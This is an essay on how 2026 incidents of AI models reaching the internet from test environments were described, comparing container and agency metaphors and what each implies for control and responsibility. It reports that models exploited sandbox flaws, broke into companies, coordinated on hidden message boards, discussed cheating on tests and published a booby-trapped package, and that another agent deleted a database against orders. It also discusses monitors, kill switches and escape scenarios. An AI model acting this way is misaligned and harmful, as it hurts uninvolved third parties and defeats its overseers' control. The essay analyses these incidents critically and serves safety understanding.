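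Meta's case also became public in August. The company said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given one of its models internet access during a test, and that the model exploited a flaw in another party's service. Cybersecurity Docket's newsletter item *Meta* quotes the statement. Google's case became public last, although its incidents dated from May. Rediff's *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'* (2026) reports that Gemini broke into three companies during an Irregular test. Irregular told Google in late July, but Google said nothing publicly until *The Wall Street Journal* asked in September. Google had considered disclosure unnecessary because the model did no damage and stopped when it recognised the mistake.

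### What crossed the boundary

The organisations describe requests going out, and access and data coming back, but they don't describe a model's weights leaving a laboratory. Anthropic states that in the three cases it reported in July, Claude did not "exfiltrate itself", which would have meant sending out a copy of its own weights. OpenAI says that, as precautions, it quarantined the weights of the research model that had done most of the damage and tightened access to weights in general.

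On these accounts, the models could do all this while running where their operators had started them. The OpenAI case comes closest to movement, because the agents started their own programs on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, but those programs were tools that the agents operated remotely. Stopping the models at OpenAI would have left the programs undirected, but Hugging Face would still have had to find and remove them.

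The cases differ more in what happened at the boundary. OpenAI had restricted network access, and its models got past the restriction by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. "Escape" fits fairly well here, if it means gaining access rather than moving away. In the tests that Irregular ran for Anthropic and Meta, the connection was already open. AISI's sandbox had a deliberate opening to the internet, and no agent tried to break out of the sandbox or attack AISI's systems. The failure there concerned what the agents were permitted to do. AISI had not told them to leave real people alone because it assumed that a model with safety training would do so anyway.

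### How the organisations worded it

The table compares seven statements from the five organisations, which are not a statistical sample. The entries for Meta and Google cover only the sentences that news outlets quoted. The Google quotations come from TechCentral.ie's *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies*.

| Statement | Subject and main verb | Is a boundary named? | Is a human failure named? |
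|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 21 July | The models "identified and exploited" a flaw | Yes, a "highly isolated environment" | No. OpenAI says it left safeguards off intentionally |
| Anthropic, 30 July | A Claude model "reached the internet" and "gained unauthorized access" | Yes, environments that "should have been sealed off" | Yes: a misconfiguration, a misunderstanding with Irregular, and too little checking |
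| AISI, 4 August | An agent "took autonomous, unsanctioned action" | Yes, but AISI says that no agent escaped | Yes: its decision on internet access, its monitoring, and errors in the task |
| Meta, August, in Cybersecurity Docket | The model "exploited a security vulnerability" | Only indirectly, as internet access given by mistake | Yes: Irregular's misconfiguration |
| OpenAI, 26 August | The models "circumvented controls" and "compromised" systems | Yes, controls that were meant to isolate the models | Partly: a team saw early signs that the leaders of the response did not understand |
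| Anthropic, September | Claude models "gained unauthorized access" | Yes, a simulation that was supposed to have no internet access | Yes: the misconfiguration, alongside the models' "recklessness" |
| Google, September, in TechCentral.ie | The model "found" information, "guessed" passwords and "stopped" | No | No. Google mentions only changes to the testing |

All seven statements use agentive wording for the break-in, which is reasonable because no person chose the targets or sent the requests. Their wording for what people did varies much more.

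Of the three organisations, AISI says most plainly what people did. It writes that "we deliberately granted internet access" and that it did not revisit an old judgment about the risk quickly enough. Anthropic says in its July statement that "a misconfiguration left" the machines connected. A misconfiguration is something a person did or failed to do, but the noun lets the sentence leave that person out. OpenAI goes a little further in its August account, where it says the importance of the agents' messages was "not apparent to the leaders" who handled the July outage. This describes an oversight without saying that anyone overlooked something. All three admit a lapse, but a sentence such as "we did not check" makes it easier to ask who should have checked.

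Agentive wording can also give credit. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said of the Gemini case that "the model acted appropriately", in a statement quoted by Rediff. Like blame, such praise draws attention to the model and away from the connection that someone had left open. A good outcome is also not enough evidence for such praise, and Google's rests on three runs. Anthropic had similarly praised its research model in July for stopping when it realised that its target was real. Its researchers later restarted the model from various points in the record of that run, and in most of these reruns it continued attacking. In September, Anthropic therefore suggested that the stop might have been luck.

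The July statements also show how escape wording spreads. OpenAI's statement uses neither "escape" nor "rogue". Nine days later, Anthropic wrote that OpenAI had disclosed that its models "had escaped an isolated test environment", whereas Claude had reached the internet "via an open path". The two cases did differ, and Anthropic explains the difference accurately. It also had an interest in pointing out the difference, because using an open path sounds less alarming than escaping.

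### Anthropic changes its account

In July, Anthropic judged its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". On this view, the fault lay mainly in the surroundings, and the models had behaved more or less sensibly given what they had been told. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) listed two faults in the models alongside the "failure of operational security". The models read evidence in whatever way let them continue the task, and they were willing to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. The September assessment calls these faults biased reasoning and recklessness, and describes the incidents as serious.

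The models had repeatedly written in their reasoning that they were in a simulation, and in July Anthropic treated this as a report of what they believed. In September it wrote that it should have avoided such strong claims. By then its researchers had rerun parts of the incidents with altered evidence. When they made it clearer to Mythos 5 that it was on the real internet, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly went ahead anyway, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. They also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same computer outputs one at a time, without the history of the run. These copies were much more likely to recognise the outputs as coming from real systems.

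Opus 4.7, by contrast, identified its target as a real company but treated it as part of the exercise. It attacked significantly less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. So "reckless" here refers to whether a model continues as signs of real harm accumulate, and what makes it stop. Researchers can test this, even though the word sounds like a judgement of character. The tests don't show whether the model has anything like a belief about where it is. Anthropic was assessing its own product, but it has given METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, access to investigate the same incidents.

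The September assessment uses both metaphors. Anthropic applies the container metaphor when it says it believes the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. It also holds that Claude should behave well when other protections fail, which treats Claude as an agent. These claims are compatible because an incident can require both a failure of isolation and bad behavior by the model.

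The same mixture appears in an illustration in the assessment, which shows a small robot under a glass dome. When the model reaches the internet, a red line passes out through the dome and the robot stays inside. This is more accurate than most of the prose about the incidents, because it shows a request leaving rather than the model. The solid dome is less accurate, since the connection had been open from the start.

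The two metaphors also lead to different instructions. Anthropic now advises testers to tell a model "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access." The old wording describes a container, and if the description is wrong, a model that finds an open connection has reason to treat it as fake. The new wording addresses an agent and remains a valid instruction even if someone has left the connection open.

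### What the headlines added

OpenAI's July announcement did not use the word "rogue", but the German broadcaster DW attributed it to the company in the headline *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026). NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* goes further and presents the supposed description as an excuse. Ann Dooms, writing for the Brussels university VUB, later argued that OpenAI itself had encouraged this framing. She has a point about the grammar, since the models are the subject of OpenAI's most dramatic sentences. Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* noted that "rogue" suggests rebellion or malice, and found experts who disagreed about whether it applied.

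Other outlets described the same event differently. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026) combines a container metaphor with an agency metaphor in its first four words. Axios's headline described a breach "caused by" a model, and The Record's described models "behind" a breach. These two headlines imply less, and "caused" leaves open whether the model chose anything.

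Journalists then applied the escape wording to cases it suited less well. Moon (2026) titled an article *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, where "also" groups Gemini with the earlier models. The article's summary attributes the hacking to a misconfiguration by Google's testing partner. Two days later, Kerns (2026) wrote that the test had gone wrong, in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, and added beneath the headline that the details pointed to human error.

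Reports of the Gemini case differ on the facts as well as the metaphor. TechCentral.ie, under its headline about breaking out of a sandbox, reported that Gemini "bypassed testing safeguards". Rediff reported that the internet connection had been left open inadvertently. Rediff's version is more likely because it matches what Anthropic and Meta said about Irregular's tests. An Irregular spokesperson also said that the Gemini incident involved the same issue, according to Republic World's *Google Gemini Hacked 3 Companies in Cybersecurity Test*. Meta had said its own case involved no sandbox escape, according to the same article. If the connection was open, Gemini did not have to break out of anything, and the first remedy was to check the existing barrier. A reader who relied on the "broke out" headline would look for a stronger barrier instead.

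AISI had tried to prevent this misunderstanding by saying that its case was not an escape. Commentators mostly avoided container metaphors and used agency metaphors instead. MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) summarised the case by saying that models "went rogue", whereas AISI had called their actions "unsanctioned", which means only that nobody had approved them. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, used "rogue" in his title and "genie behavior" in his text. The two terms fit together badly, because the genie in most modern jokes causes trouble by doing exactly what people ask.

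In *Incident Report*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that it was AISI "who accidentally attacked other companies" while testing models with their safety filters off. His wording is as selective as the headlines about rogue models, because nobody at AISI picked the targets or knew about them. But AISI did set up the test, and his sentence shows that a writer with the same facts and about as many words could present AISI, rather than the models, as the attacker.

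The Philadelphia Inquirer headline *Anthropic is second major AI company to reveal its systems hacked other* (2026) presents the systems as the ones acting, but the word "its" shows that they belong to Anthropic, whereas the phrase "AI models go rogue" doesn't mention an owner.

Broadcasters and columnists, who had more room, seldom kept to one metaphor. The headline of an NPR report, *Recent AI 'escapes' are a warning* (Ruwitch, 2026), puts "escapes" in quotation marks, which suggests that somebody had doubts about the word. The quotation marks were lost on air, where the presenter introduced the report by saying that models "have been escaping test environments". The report also attributed a survival instinct, pride and a desire for money to various models. The genie metaphor appeared again in the report, this time from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who remarked that people always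 use their third wish to undo the first two.

The Irish Times' *AI apes fiction as OpenAI and Anthropic models go rogue* (2026) has the fullest mixture of container and agency metaphors. The models go rogue in the headline, have "escaped into the wider web" in the caption, and get past barriers that were supposed to be "airtight". The article also describes Claude as not knowing it had "gone for a wander". This is gentler than "rogue" and describes one feature of the case better, since people out for a walk can cross a boundary without noticing. It fits the rest of the case less well, because wandering is aimless and Claude was looking for a hidden piece of text throughout. The claim that Claude did not know follows Anthropic's account of 30 July, which was a week old when the article appeared. The company withdrew part of that account in September.

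## What does the picture of a leaking box imply about control and responsibility?

When an oil tank leaks into a neighbour's garden, nobody asks what the oil intended. Oil does nothing by itself, so the harm must lie in its escape from the tank. It escaped through a hole, and responsibility for the hole falls on whoever built, installed or inspected the tank. To prevent another leak, people mend the hole, test the tank and inspect it more often.

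Container metaphors lead people to reason about AI in the same way. If the contents are passive, harm means that something crossed the boundary. Whoever built or maintains the boundary is therefore at fault, and control consists of sealing, testing and inspecting it. Anyone who reasons this way about an incident will soon focus on configuration files and interviews with engineers, and stop thinking about the model.

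Soon after OpenAI's July announcement, Jason Keirstead, a technology executive at LangGuard AI, told The Stack that it left him with many questions about how the company's sandbox procedure operates, "and who designed it". Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, stated the keeper's duty more bluntly in Scientific American: "You have to be able to contain it." Hobbhahn also accepted the word "rogue" for behaviour that strayed so far from what OpenAI intended, which shows that one person can use both the container and agency metaphors.

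A hole can cause a leak without the keeper being at fault, because the keeper deserves blame only if someone could have known about the hole. OpenAI says that it had tested and validated the sandbox, and that the models exploited flaws nobody had known about. An expert quoted by SecurityBrief UK objects that OpenAI had never tested the isolation against an autonomous attacker. Both statements may be true, since a sandbox can pass other tests and still fail against an autonomous attacker.

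What people at OpenAI knew beforehand is better evidence of blame. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and responders traced it to agents using their improvised message board to move through the network. The staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop. The Stack also cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had been warned that its training approach could lead to a "breakaway hacking incident".

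### Klonick's door

Kate Klonick, a law professor at St. John's University in New York, set out this line of reasoning most fully in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed* (2026), published eight days after OpenAI's announcement. Klonick sorts the reactions by how they explain the break-in. Admirers of AI said it happened because OpenAI's models were so good, and Hugging Face's own chief executive called the models' autonomy "quite mind-blowing". People who fear that AI will destroy humanity gave the same explanation but drew the opposite conclusion. One of them, Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI, renewed his call for an international ban on superintelligent AI. Many security specialists said instead that OpenAI had been bad at its job.

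Klonick mostly sides with the specialists. She quotes Dan Guido of the security firm Trail of Bits, who called the incident "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". Jake Williams of IANS Research remarked that a story about a model escaping its sandbox can also be heard as an admission that someone built the sandbox wrong. He strongly suspected a failure of control in OpenAI's laboratory, and he asked why any business would trust the company with sensitive data again. A company loses customers if people think it built the sandbox wrong, whereas talk of an "escape" leads them to admire or fear the model instead.

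Klonick mainly objects to how OpenAI told the story. OpenAI's July statement calls the incident "unprecedented", refers to "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" and describes models "going to extreme lengths". Klonick thinks this language made a failure of the company's own safeguards sound like an achievement by its models, and she writes that "the apology doubles as an advertisement." Even the remedy looked to her like salesmanship, because OpenAI brought its victim into a programme that gives selected defenders access to its models. She thinks OpenAI made the best of a crisis with a public share sale coming up, but she does not suggest that it arranged the break-in for publicity.

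Klonick calls this pattern "criti-hype", a term she takes from the technology historian Lee Vinsel. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on AI regulation, defines it as criticism that both needs and feeds the hype about a technology. Someone who warns that a product is dangerously powerful also tells buyers that it is powerful. The paper's example is the European Union's AI Act. Early drafts dealt with mass emotional manipulation, until campaigners drew attention to the harm that emotion-reading software was actually doing. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) lists other ways talk of human extinction can help companies. It encourages investment and lets them appear to welcome regulation while drawing attention away from less dramatic issues such as copyright and surveillance.

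But a company can profit from a true statement. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) answers the charge that Elon Musk warned about AI to increase sales by pointing out that, two years before anyone made the charge, he gave $10 million to keep AI beneficial. At most, the donation clears only Musk of the charge, and it doesn't settle whether his warnings were accurate.

In the OpenAI case, outsiders confirmed part of what Klonick regards as advertising. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, told NPR that the incident showed the highest level of autonomy yet seen in a language model used for hacking. According to The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind*, researchers who studied Hugging Face's timeline found that the techniques were old and the attack was noisy. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the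 "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* likewise attributes the novelty to the operator's speed and autonomy rather than its techniques.

There was both a feat of sorts and a failure, and Shea-Blymyer's own comparison covers both. He imagines telling a student to be as bad as possible, locking the student in a room, leaving for the weekend, and coming back to find the room empty. The student's exit is impressive, but most people would also fault whoever left the student there for the weekend.

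Klonick is a little hard on the July statement, which does say that OpenAI left safeguards off on purpose and would strengthen its containment and monitoring. Her closing explanation, that "someone left the door open", is also inexact. OpenAI's models exploited a flaw, so a faulty lock would be a closer comparison. An open door describes the cases Anthropic disclosed the day after her article appeared. Her general charge is better supported. In August, OpenAI admitted that it had not run the monitors it used on much of its other work during these tests. It estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face.

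Klonick thinks the wording matters because lawmakers choose remedies to fit the story they have heard. The day after OpenAI's announcement, two members of Congress introduced a bill requiring large AI companies to be able to shut down their systems. She argues that a kill switch addresses the problem of a machine that is too powerful, but not that of a company that disables its own safeguards and exposes a stranger to harm, with no outside oversight and no clear liability. Lawmakers also find it hard to replace a rule once everyone has adapted to it. Klonick's example is the rules behind websites' cookie notices, which remain although people know they achieve little.

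She would have Congress "regulate the door" with four measures:

- mandatory reporting of incidents;
- independent audits of how companies contain and test their models;
- liability rules for harm to third parties;
- security standards for companies' internal attack tests.

Most existing and proposed AI rules do not cover what laboratories do with models internally, which is where this break-in began. All four measures apply to the keeper, so a legislator can support them without having an opinion about what goes on inside a model, which is a considerable practical advantage. But Klonick's contrast between doors and kill switches is too simple. Factories fit emergency stops to presses, which nobody regards as agents, and an AI company that takes containment seriously will want a kill switch too.

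### Downwind of the laboratory

In *Downwind of the Labs*, Rich Mogull (2026), chief analyst at the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, considers a larger container, the chemical plant. He recalls that people who train for chemical spills learn to park uphill and upwind. He argues that governments regulate chemical plants because a plume drifts past the fence and over a town whose residents never signed a contract with the plant.

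Ordinary computer failures seldom harm outsiders in this way. When a large cloud service fails, most of the damage falls on customers who chose it and accepted its terms. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike brought down about 8.5 million computers, but everyone directly affected had chosen to install the product. Hugging Face had made no such choice and was, as Mogull puts it, "simply downwind" of OpenAI's test.

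The comparison to a chemical plant shifts attention from blame to liability. People whose gardens a chemical plant has poisoned want someone to pay for the clean-up, even if the manager was careful. Mogull expects that if incidents continue and the laboratories cannot demonstrate control, governments will step in with "a sledgehammer instead of a screwdriver". He adds that any organisation that gives agents passwords and network access is setting up a small chemical plant of its own.

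Mogull believes these were the first significant accidents of this sort to hit an organisation that had no relationship with the company behind them. There were smaller ones earlier. For example, Martijn Koster presumably had no contract with whoever ran the robot that crashed his web server in the 1990s.

"Downwind" is not quite right, though. The wind carries a plume to whoever happens to live there, but OpenAI's models picked Hugging Face because they inferred that it might have the answers to the test. Being further away would not have protected it. Mogull's practical advice also assumes that an agent is adversarial, which no plant manager assumes about chlorine. He tells operators to isolate the agent, to monitor it without relying on its own logs, and to keep a kill switch that works without its cooperation.

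### Safety levels from microbiology

The most formal container metaphor for AI comes from laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for increasingly capable models. The policy defined AI Safety Levels, "modeled loosely after" the US government's biosafety levels. If a model became capable of helping someone make a biological weapon, for example, the company would have to introduce stricter safeguards.

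The University of North Carolina's *Biological Safety Manual* describes biological containment as a combination of cabinets and sealed containers close to the hazard, airlocks and ventilation in the surrounding building, protective clothing, and working procedures. It calls strict adherence to standard laboratory practice the most important element, so even in biology, containment depends mainly on how people behave.

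Each of the four biosafety levels is a combination of these measures. Microbes themselves fall into risk groups, and the manual contains a warning not to confuse these with biosafety levels. Work with a microbe from risk group 3 does not necessarily require a level 3 laboratory, because the level depends on what the staff intend to do.

Anthropic resolved a similar ambiguity in its levels, which at first referred both to models and to safeguards. Since October 2024 they have referred only to safeguards, according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

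Deciding when a model needed the next level turned out to be harder. Anthropic (2026), explaining that February's rewrite of the policy, reported that the thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported was also inconclusive, and more powerful models are available by the time such a study ends. The company now considers fixed lists of controls for future levels "overly rigid" and says developers should instead make a strong argument that the risk is acceptable, however they achieve that. It keeps the level names for safeguards already in use.

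Microbiologists also have a method for handling material they know little about, and it may suit AI better than the levels do. Hospital laboratory staff seldom know what is in an incoming blood sample, so they take specific precautions with every sample. Mogull's advice to assume an agent is adversarial follows the same principle.

### Harm without a leak

An agent's permissions come in degrees, so it makes little sense to ask whether the agent is in or out, as we might ask about water in a tank. An office agent might be able to read everyone's calendar but change only one, write to colleagues but not to customers, and pay bills of up to £50. Even OpenAI's "highly isolated" environment had its software server, and Keirstead thought access to it was entirely unnecessary.

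Keirstead was applying the principle of least privilege, under which a program gets only the permissions its task requires. SANS Internet Storm Center recommends the same principle, along with short-lived passwords and keys. Walls don't usually have a time limit, so people who think only of walls may not think to limit how long access lasts.

Permissions that were sensible at the start of a task can also become too generous while it runs. Daniel Alabi, an engineer at the University of Illinois, thinks OpenAI relied on a single assessment made when the test began (Ramesh, 2026, *When the sandbox won't hold*). Whenever an agent gains a new capability, Alabi wants a new assessment of what it can do, which tools it may use and whether the task should continue. Periodic inspection works for a tank because steel rusts slowly, but an agent that finds a password can do new things within a minute.

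Some harm occurs without anything escaping the box. Butler Lampson's borrowed program could calculate wrongly as well as leak, and confining it did not prevent the wrong answers. When a chatbot tells a user how to make a poison, the harmful information comes through its normal output. Anthropic's safeguards against this include classifiers, programs that screen users' questions and the model's answers.

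Anthropic's policy also considers sabotage by models that an AI company uses throughout its own work. Such a model might manipulate the training of its successors, or the evidence the company uses to judge their safety, without leaving the place where the company put it. The policy suggests restricting access, reviewing code and monitoring the models, which is similar to managing a building. It also asks for evidence that the models lack a propensity to deceive, which has no counterpart in a container.

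People who picture a box tend to picture a single wall, so any hole seems like a disaster. Biosafety has never relied on one barrier, and OpenAI says its new controls should ensure that one compromised part does not by itself open a way to the internet. Some protective layers are not barriers. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning may only page an engineer, but like a smoke detector, it is useful because it doesn't depend on the walls. After the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects that engineer to pause the activity unless the alert proves to be false within 30 minutes.

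### Can any box hold a capable system?

OpenAI's account gives good reason to think that the contents of a sandbox matter, whereas the picture of a leaking box treats them as passive. Some agents that came across the others' messages declined to join in, and one wrote that the activity was "clearly unethical". These agents worked under the same kind of restrictions as the rest, so the restrictions cannot explain the difference. Water under pressure, which gets through any crack without wanting to, is a fair comparison for blind trial and error. It does not fit the agents that read a published paper about their test and changed their plans because of it.

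Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, on the site If Anyone Builds It, that no box will hold a sufficiently capable AI system. They say developers won't try to box one, because an AI system that can read email and use the web makes more money than one that can't. They also argue that a box couldn't keep an AI both safe and useful. Burying the computers in a dozen metres of concrete would stop an AI from doing harm, but the AI would be "safe but useless". They reason that people build AI to change the world, and any channel through which it can do that is also a channel for harm.

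Suppose that an AI may talk only to one person, Alice, and that her employers hope it will give them miraculous new technology. Alice must then carry out many steps that she does not fully understand, because if people understood them all, they could have invented the technology without the AI. In Yudkowsky's game, the AI has to persuade a gatekeeper to open the box, but here it can act through Alice as she does her job, even while the box stays shut.

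The argument succeeds if Alice cannot check what she receives, but sometimes she can. A completed sudoku takes a minute to check, however clever its solver. Checking that a new drug does what its description says and nothing else is much harder. The site's general claim, that allowing an AI to affect the world means losing the safety, is therefore too strong. How much safety people lose depends on how wide the channel is and how well they can check what comes through it. People may lose nearly all of it with the inventions that Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind.

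The software engineer Sean Goedecke is less worried about an AI escaping in secret. *Powerful AIs might escape containment by releasing themselves as open-weight models* points out that the old debate imagined a program small enough to hide on other people's computers. Goedecke roughly guesses that Claude Mythos needs 20 or 30 of the most expensive AI chips, and somebody would notice that millions of dollars' worth of hardware was in use. But a model whose weights got out might pass for a new open-weight model, one that anybody may download and run. Companies would then compete to run it, and its developer could not withdraw it.

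Goedecke considers the objection that a mere tool cannot escape because it doesn't want anything. He replies that current models seem to have something like a personality, which might grow into self-interest or a convincing imitation of it. He would call it escaping if an agent put its own weights on the internet. This prediction is speculative. Goedecke thinks getting hold of the weights would probably be the hardest part, and the laboratories reported no case of it in the 2026 incidents. Still, he points out that the people outside might be eager to take the contents in, which the picture of a box leaves out.

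Developers also release powerful models on purpose. Schneier (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, agrees with Klonick that OpenAI turned "a major security failure" into an opportunity for publicity, but he does not share her faith in regulation. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had just released Kimi K3, a free model that rivals the American ones and people can run without restrictions. Schneier concludes that attempts at control, from export rules to kill switches, are "all futile", and that defenders need the best AI they can get. He seems right that such controls cannot stop a capability from spreading, but a better barrier at OpenAI could still have spared Hugging Face.

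People who build boundaries reply that a container need not assume passive contents, just as a bank vault doesn't depend on a theory of how burglars behave. An article from the Cloud Security Alliance argues that security teams should not base their controls on predictions of a model's behaviour, because nobody has a complete list of what it might try next. They can control the boundary around what the model may do, provided something outside the model enforces it. SANS Internet Storm Center gives the same advice whether the attacker is a person or a model.

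This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that containment requires a docile AI. It also means engineers don't have to determine what a model wants, which they currently can't do reliably. But the missing list is also a problem for the boundary. A rule that permits only named actions doesn't require a list of attacks, but the software that enforces it may contain flaws that nobody has found, as OpenAI's did. The reply also helps little with Alice, who receives only what the rules permit.

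OpenAI is building more isolated sandboxes and also training its models to stop or ask for help when a task turns out to be impossible. The training has no counterpart in the picture of a leaking box, because a liquid can't be taught.

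## What does the picture of a wandering agent imply about control and responsibility?

When a pupil goes missing on a school trip to a museum, the teachers ask where he might have wanted to go rather than inspecting the museum's walls. Once they find him, they ask whether he knew he had to stay with the group, and the head teacher asks whose job it was to watch him.

Agency metaphors lead people to think of an AI system as choosing what to do, and so to conclude that if harm results, the system must have chosen badly. They then blame the system, or whoever raised or supervised it. They see control as teaching or persuading the system to choose better, watching it in case it doesn't, and bringing it back if it has already left.

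Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) warns that an agent with a goal "may decide that hacking, deception or rule-breaking is worth the payoff". The article responds to a hack in Australia that began when a man asked his AI assistant to book a sold-out fitness class. Readers of that warning will probably wonder why the assistant thought a fitness class was worth breaking rules for, and may not think to ask what the man had permitted it to do.

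### From choice to recapture

AI agents choose in the sense that they select among options. OpenAI's models, for example, picked Hugging Face as their target. A chess program also selects its moves, but nobody blames it for taking a bishop. Blame requires more than selection, usually that the chooser could understand the reasons against an act and be moved by them. People use "chose" in both senses, so they can easily move from recording what a program selected to judging its character.

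The idea that somebody raised the system also needs care. In *AI agents are self-enacting storybooks of human culture*, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi reject the comparison between people who hope to align AI with human values while it is "young and impressionable" and Aristotle, who tried to moderate the temper of the young Alexander the Great. They think a model is more like a vast epic that can narrate itself and act out its own story.

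Comparing developers to parents or tutors also makes their responsibility look smaller. Parents become less responsible for a child's actions as the child grows up, and few people blame Aristotle because his former pupil Alexander burned Persepolis. A manufacturer's responsibility does not shrink as its product becomes more capable. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson suspects that AI companies would like less responsibility. In *Anthropic's AI Psychosis Is Covering Up a Gambling Problem*, Bryson (2026) accuses Anthropic, which holds that its models may deserve moral consideration, of trying to train something that is "theirs but not their responsibility". Whatever its motives, the company did accept part of the fault for its own incidents in its September assessment.

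The remedies that the agency metaphor suggests all have technical counterparts, some closer than others. Training changes how a model behaves, and developers can check the result by running many copies from the same moment, which no parent can do with a child. Persuasion corresponds to written instructions, which work only if the model follows them. The technology founder Jason Lemkin told a coding agent from Replit not to change his database without permission, but it deleted the whole database, as Clarke (2025) reports in *In the rush to embrace AI, companies see their 'agents' go rogue*. Software that denied the agent access to the live database would not have depended on the agent following instructions.

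Supervision helps only if the supervisor can step in. The AI safety specialist Summer Yue found that her assistant, OpenClaw, was about to delete a batch of her emails without permission. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer, according to Northeastern University's *AI has been stepping out of bounds. Should you be worried?* The remedy that worked was an off switch, which works equally well on machines that nobody thinks of as agents.

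Recapture is the part of the picture that fits AI agents worst. Infobae's *Esto es realmente grave* (2026), a New York Times essay in Spanish, reports that a second group of OpenAI agents began getting onto the internet in May and used an abandoned German programming wiki to discuss how to cheat on tests. Sydney Von Arx, one of the researchers who discovered them, said that people need to find these agents, which makes it sound as if they must be tracked down. But if agents run on their developer's own machines, as OpenAI's did in the July attack, finding them means reading logs and stopping processes. A search beyond those machines would be necessary only if a copy of the weights were running somewhere else.

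### Strays and rebels

"Drift", "stray" and "wander" are milder than "rogue" because they suggest no ill will. A boat drifts when nobody is steering it, so "drift" is barely an agency metaphor. "Stray" suggests a dog whose owner expects it to come home without a fight, whereas "rogue" suggests a revolt.

Whether people picture an AI system as a stray or a rebel affects what they prepare for. They give a stray clearer boundaries and closer attention. They expect a rebel to hide, resist shutdown and take advantage of any trust, so they disarm it before they try to reason with it. Headline writers sometimes mix the two pictures. A Politico headline of July 2026, which appears in the Physics Forums thread *Agentic-AI/LLM 'misbehavior' or 'going rogue'*, combined "rogue models", which suggests rebellion, with "roamed the internet for 4 days", which suggests wandering.

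Aanjhan Ranganathan, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, prefers the milder picture. He told the university's news service that AI "hasn't gone rogue" and isn't malicious, and compared its failures to a child's genuine confusion about rules. The reporter adds the example of a toddler who throws away the family's tax documents while tidying up. Ranganathan makes the comparison because a model receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text, so it may treat a sentence in somebody's email as a command. That explains some incidents well, but OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face case includes no mention of a stray sentence that ordered an attack.

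Anthony Aguirre, head of the campaign group the Future of Life Institute, objected in the same article that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had done what "would be felonies if committed by a human". His point is about how serious the acts were, which does not settle whether the child comparison is right, since a toddler can burn down a house without meaning any harm.

Knowing whether the system had registered the limit it crossed would help to settle the question. Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote an outside report on the Hugging Face attack, told the writer of the Infobae essay that the model definitely knew it was not supposed to hack the company. Some of the agents had called the activity unethical in writing, which supports him. But Anthropic had to withdraw strong claims about its models' beliefs that it had based on their written reasoning, so a quotation from a log is not enough to show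 that a model knew. Even a model that registered the limit need not have been hostile, since OpenAI's agents were trying to pass a test that OpenAI had given them.

Ajeya Cotra, another of the report's authors, compared the agents to employees, who can go off and do things. If that comparison is right, the best model for "rogue" may be the rogue trader. Nick Leeson, whose hidden losses ruined Barings Bank in 1995, exceeded his limits and kept trading because he hoped to win the money back, not because he was rebelling against his employer. Barings had let him both make and settle the trades, which removed an obvious check on his figures. "Rogue" was a fair description of his conduct, but it also suited managers who did not want to discuss their own conduct.

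### The people left out of the sentence

The main criticism of the phrase "going rogue" is that it hides the people who made and ran the system. The artist and writer Eryk Salvaggio collected headlines from The New York Times and The Washington Post in which OpenAI's models "went rogue", and one from Wired in which they "escaped containment". *The System From Nowhere* (Salvaggio, 2026) argues that such headlines leave out most of the story. OpenAI trained a model to be good at finding security flaws, removed the blocks on using that skill, tested it on a machine with a network connection, and then "acted surprised" when the model found some.

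Salvaggio argues that the question an observer asks depends on where they draw the edge of the system. Someone who counts only the model asks why the model did it, while someone who includes the people who built and deployed it asks which of their decisions led it to behave this way. He overstates the case slightly, because the network connection was restricted and the models got past the restriction through an unknown flaw. But the decisions he lists are real, and a reader could not guess them from the headlines.

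Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, thinks the phrase also does practical damage. *'Going rogue'* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes a post in which he wrote that such language "makes the challenge of control much harder than it already is". Seth told the BBC that people use it because the systems are so complicated, but that in Anthropic's case the agents were doing exactly what people had told them to do. This is true of their objective, since testers had told the models to break into a target, but not of everything they did to reach it. For example, Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped program in a public software library without being told to.

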